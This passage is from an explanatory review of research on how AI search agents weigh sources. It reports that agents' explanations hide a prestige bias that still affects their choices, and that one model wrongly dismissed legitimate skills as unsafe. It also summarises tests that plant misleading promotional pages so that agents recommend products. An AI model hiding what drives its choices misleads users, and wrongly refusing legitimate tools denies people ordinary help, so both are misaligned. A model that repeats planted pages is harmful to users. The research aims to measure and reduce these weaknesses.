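A strong instruction to judge only the abstracts cut the share of changed choices from 44.2% to 31.4%. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A user who reads an agent's explanation may therefore see no sign that prestige still affects its choices. Favoring prestigious sources isn't always a mistake, because a strict journal's approval is some evidence that a result is true, even though it doesn't make the paper more relevant to a query.

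### What deployed systems cite

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, put 100 questions to 12 AI models and search tools and graded the 3,996 web pages they returned. Each page got eight scores from 1 to 5. *Freshness* measures whether a page is up to date for the question, and *domain authority* measures the standing of the website. Here are the average scores for six of the systems:

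| System | Freshness | Domain authority | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.49 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.51 |
| Google Search | 4.06 | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4.36 | 4.18 | 4.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.74 | 3.99 | 4.13 |

Gemini 3 Pro cited the freshest pages, and GPT-5 cited the most authoritative. Across all pages, freshness had almost no correlation with any of the other scores, so a fresh page was about as likely to be authoritative as an older one. An agent can't infer authority from freshness or freshness from authority, but it shouldn't have to give up much authority to find current pages.

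A language model graded the pages after the researchers calibrated it on 45 pages that two students had graded by hand. Its freshness scores differed from the students' by 0.91 points on average, which is more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Google. Averaging over hundreds of pages reduces random errors, but not a consistent tendency to grade some kinds of page too high. The accuracy score also depends partly on whether a page cites primary sources, so a false page with plausible references could score well. One author is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third overall.

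None of these scores shows whether the author was close enough to events to know about them. A local newspaper is often the first to hear that a local company's chief executive has resigned. In November 2026, *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared the news sources that four language models and three search engines returned for 1,901 events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in their own language, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

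For questions in English about events in a single country, all four models also drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in local languages, the results were mixed, and Grok drew on a wider range. A narrow range makes confirmation harder, because an agent that relies on the same few international outlets may find one news agency's report repeated in several of them.

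A domestic outlet isn't necessarily reliable, and Kerche and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How often agents repeat unreliable pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often a misleading page changes an agent's advice. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and placed misleading pages among the search results. Each page promoted a particular product or service. This is how often the model's answer recommended it:

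| Model | Answers that recommended it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% |

The test assumes that the misleading pages have already reached the search results, so ordinary users would get such advice less often than in the test. *SafeSearch* (2025), an earlier benchmark that covered a wider range of harms, found a much higher rate for an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, which gave the harmful result in 90.5% of cases with a simple search setup.

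In one part of the test, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product 39% of the time when one page promoted it and 77% of the time when three apparently separate sources did. Repeating a single source had almost no effect, unlike in the experiments with small models. Gemini 3 Flash may be better at ignoring obvious copies, or the difference may come from the task. But it didn't check whether the agreeing sources were independent.

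When Chen and colleagues told three models to examine and cross-check their sources, all three recommended the product less often. MiniMax M2.7 improved the most, from 17.4% to 6.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash still recommended it 24.6% of the time. Asking a model to review its own answer would probably help less. On questions about consumer technology, the models rated the credibility of their own misled answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate grader gave the same answers 0.30.

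A low score in the table doesn't prove good judgement. GPT-5.4 mini ran only 1.36 searches per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely more on what they learned in training. A model that ignores new pages will rarely repeat false claims from them, but it will also miss a real resignation.

A smaller test shows both errors. It concerned skills, add-ons that give an AI assistant called OpenClaw new abilities. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight cases out of ten, while GPT-5.4 mini never did. When the results included false pages about a skill that didn't exist, Claude rejected the skill all ten times and GPT-5.4 mini recommended installing it all ten times. A test with only false pages would have given Claude a perfect score despite its errors with ordinary results.

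A single new page can also fool deployed assistants when nothing else on the web covers the subject, because they have no older, more trusted page to compare it with. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain falsely wrote on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Claude wasn't fooled.

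### Scoring sources by what turns out to be true

Most of these studies treat reputation as the measure of reliability, checking whether a model agrees with expert ratings or cites websites of high standing. But Google's researchers compared the accuracy of web pages with their popularity and found that obscure sites can be accurate and popular ones inaccurate. To find out whether models can recognise reliable sources, researchers need to compare the models' judgements with what later proves to be true.

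Researchers could start by spending a week collecting several thousand specific claims that public records will soon confirm or refute, such as claims about executives' departures, product recalls and court rulings. The claims should come from official sites, newspapers, trade blogs and forums, and be newer than the models' training data. Each model would state the probability that each claim is true. A few months later, the researchers would check the records and calculate Brier scores, which are lower when the stated probabilities are closer to the truth.

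Suppose a newspaper turns out to be right about 92 of 100 claims and a trade forum about 85 of 100. Two models rate every claim according to its source:

| | Model A's probability | Model B's probability | Claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Trade forum | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.10 | |

Both models rank the newspaper above the forum, so they would have the same rank correlation with experts who ranked the two that way. But model A would reject every claim from the forum, although most were true, and its Brier score is no better than if it had given every claim a probability of 50%.

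The records must be independent of the sources, or a newspaper could confirm its own stories. The models should also rate each claim a second time without seeing who made it. Otherwise a model could score well by judging which claims are plausible, even if it couldn't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

If the researchers checked 100 claims from a site and found 85% of them accurate, that figure would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points. Most forums and blogs won't have that many checkable claims in a week, so the researchers would have to collect for longer or group similar sites together. They should also report accuracy separately for each subject, because a forum that is reliable on executives' departures may be unreliable on medicine.

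If knowing the source makes models' probabilities much better, developers can let agents rely on the models' judgement of sources. If it makes little difference or makes the probabilities worse, agents will need measured accuracy records from outside the model, and should treat the reliability of sites without a record as unknown.
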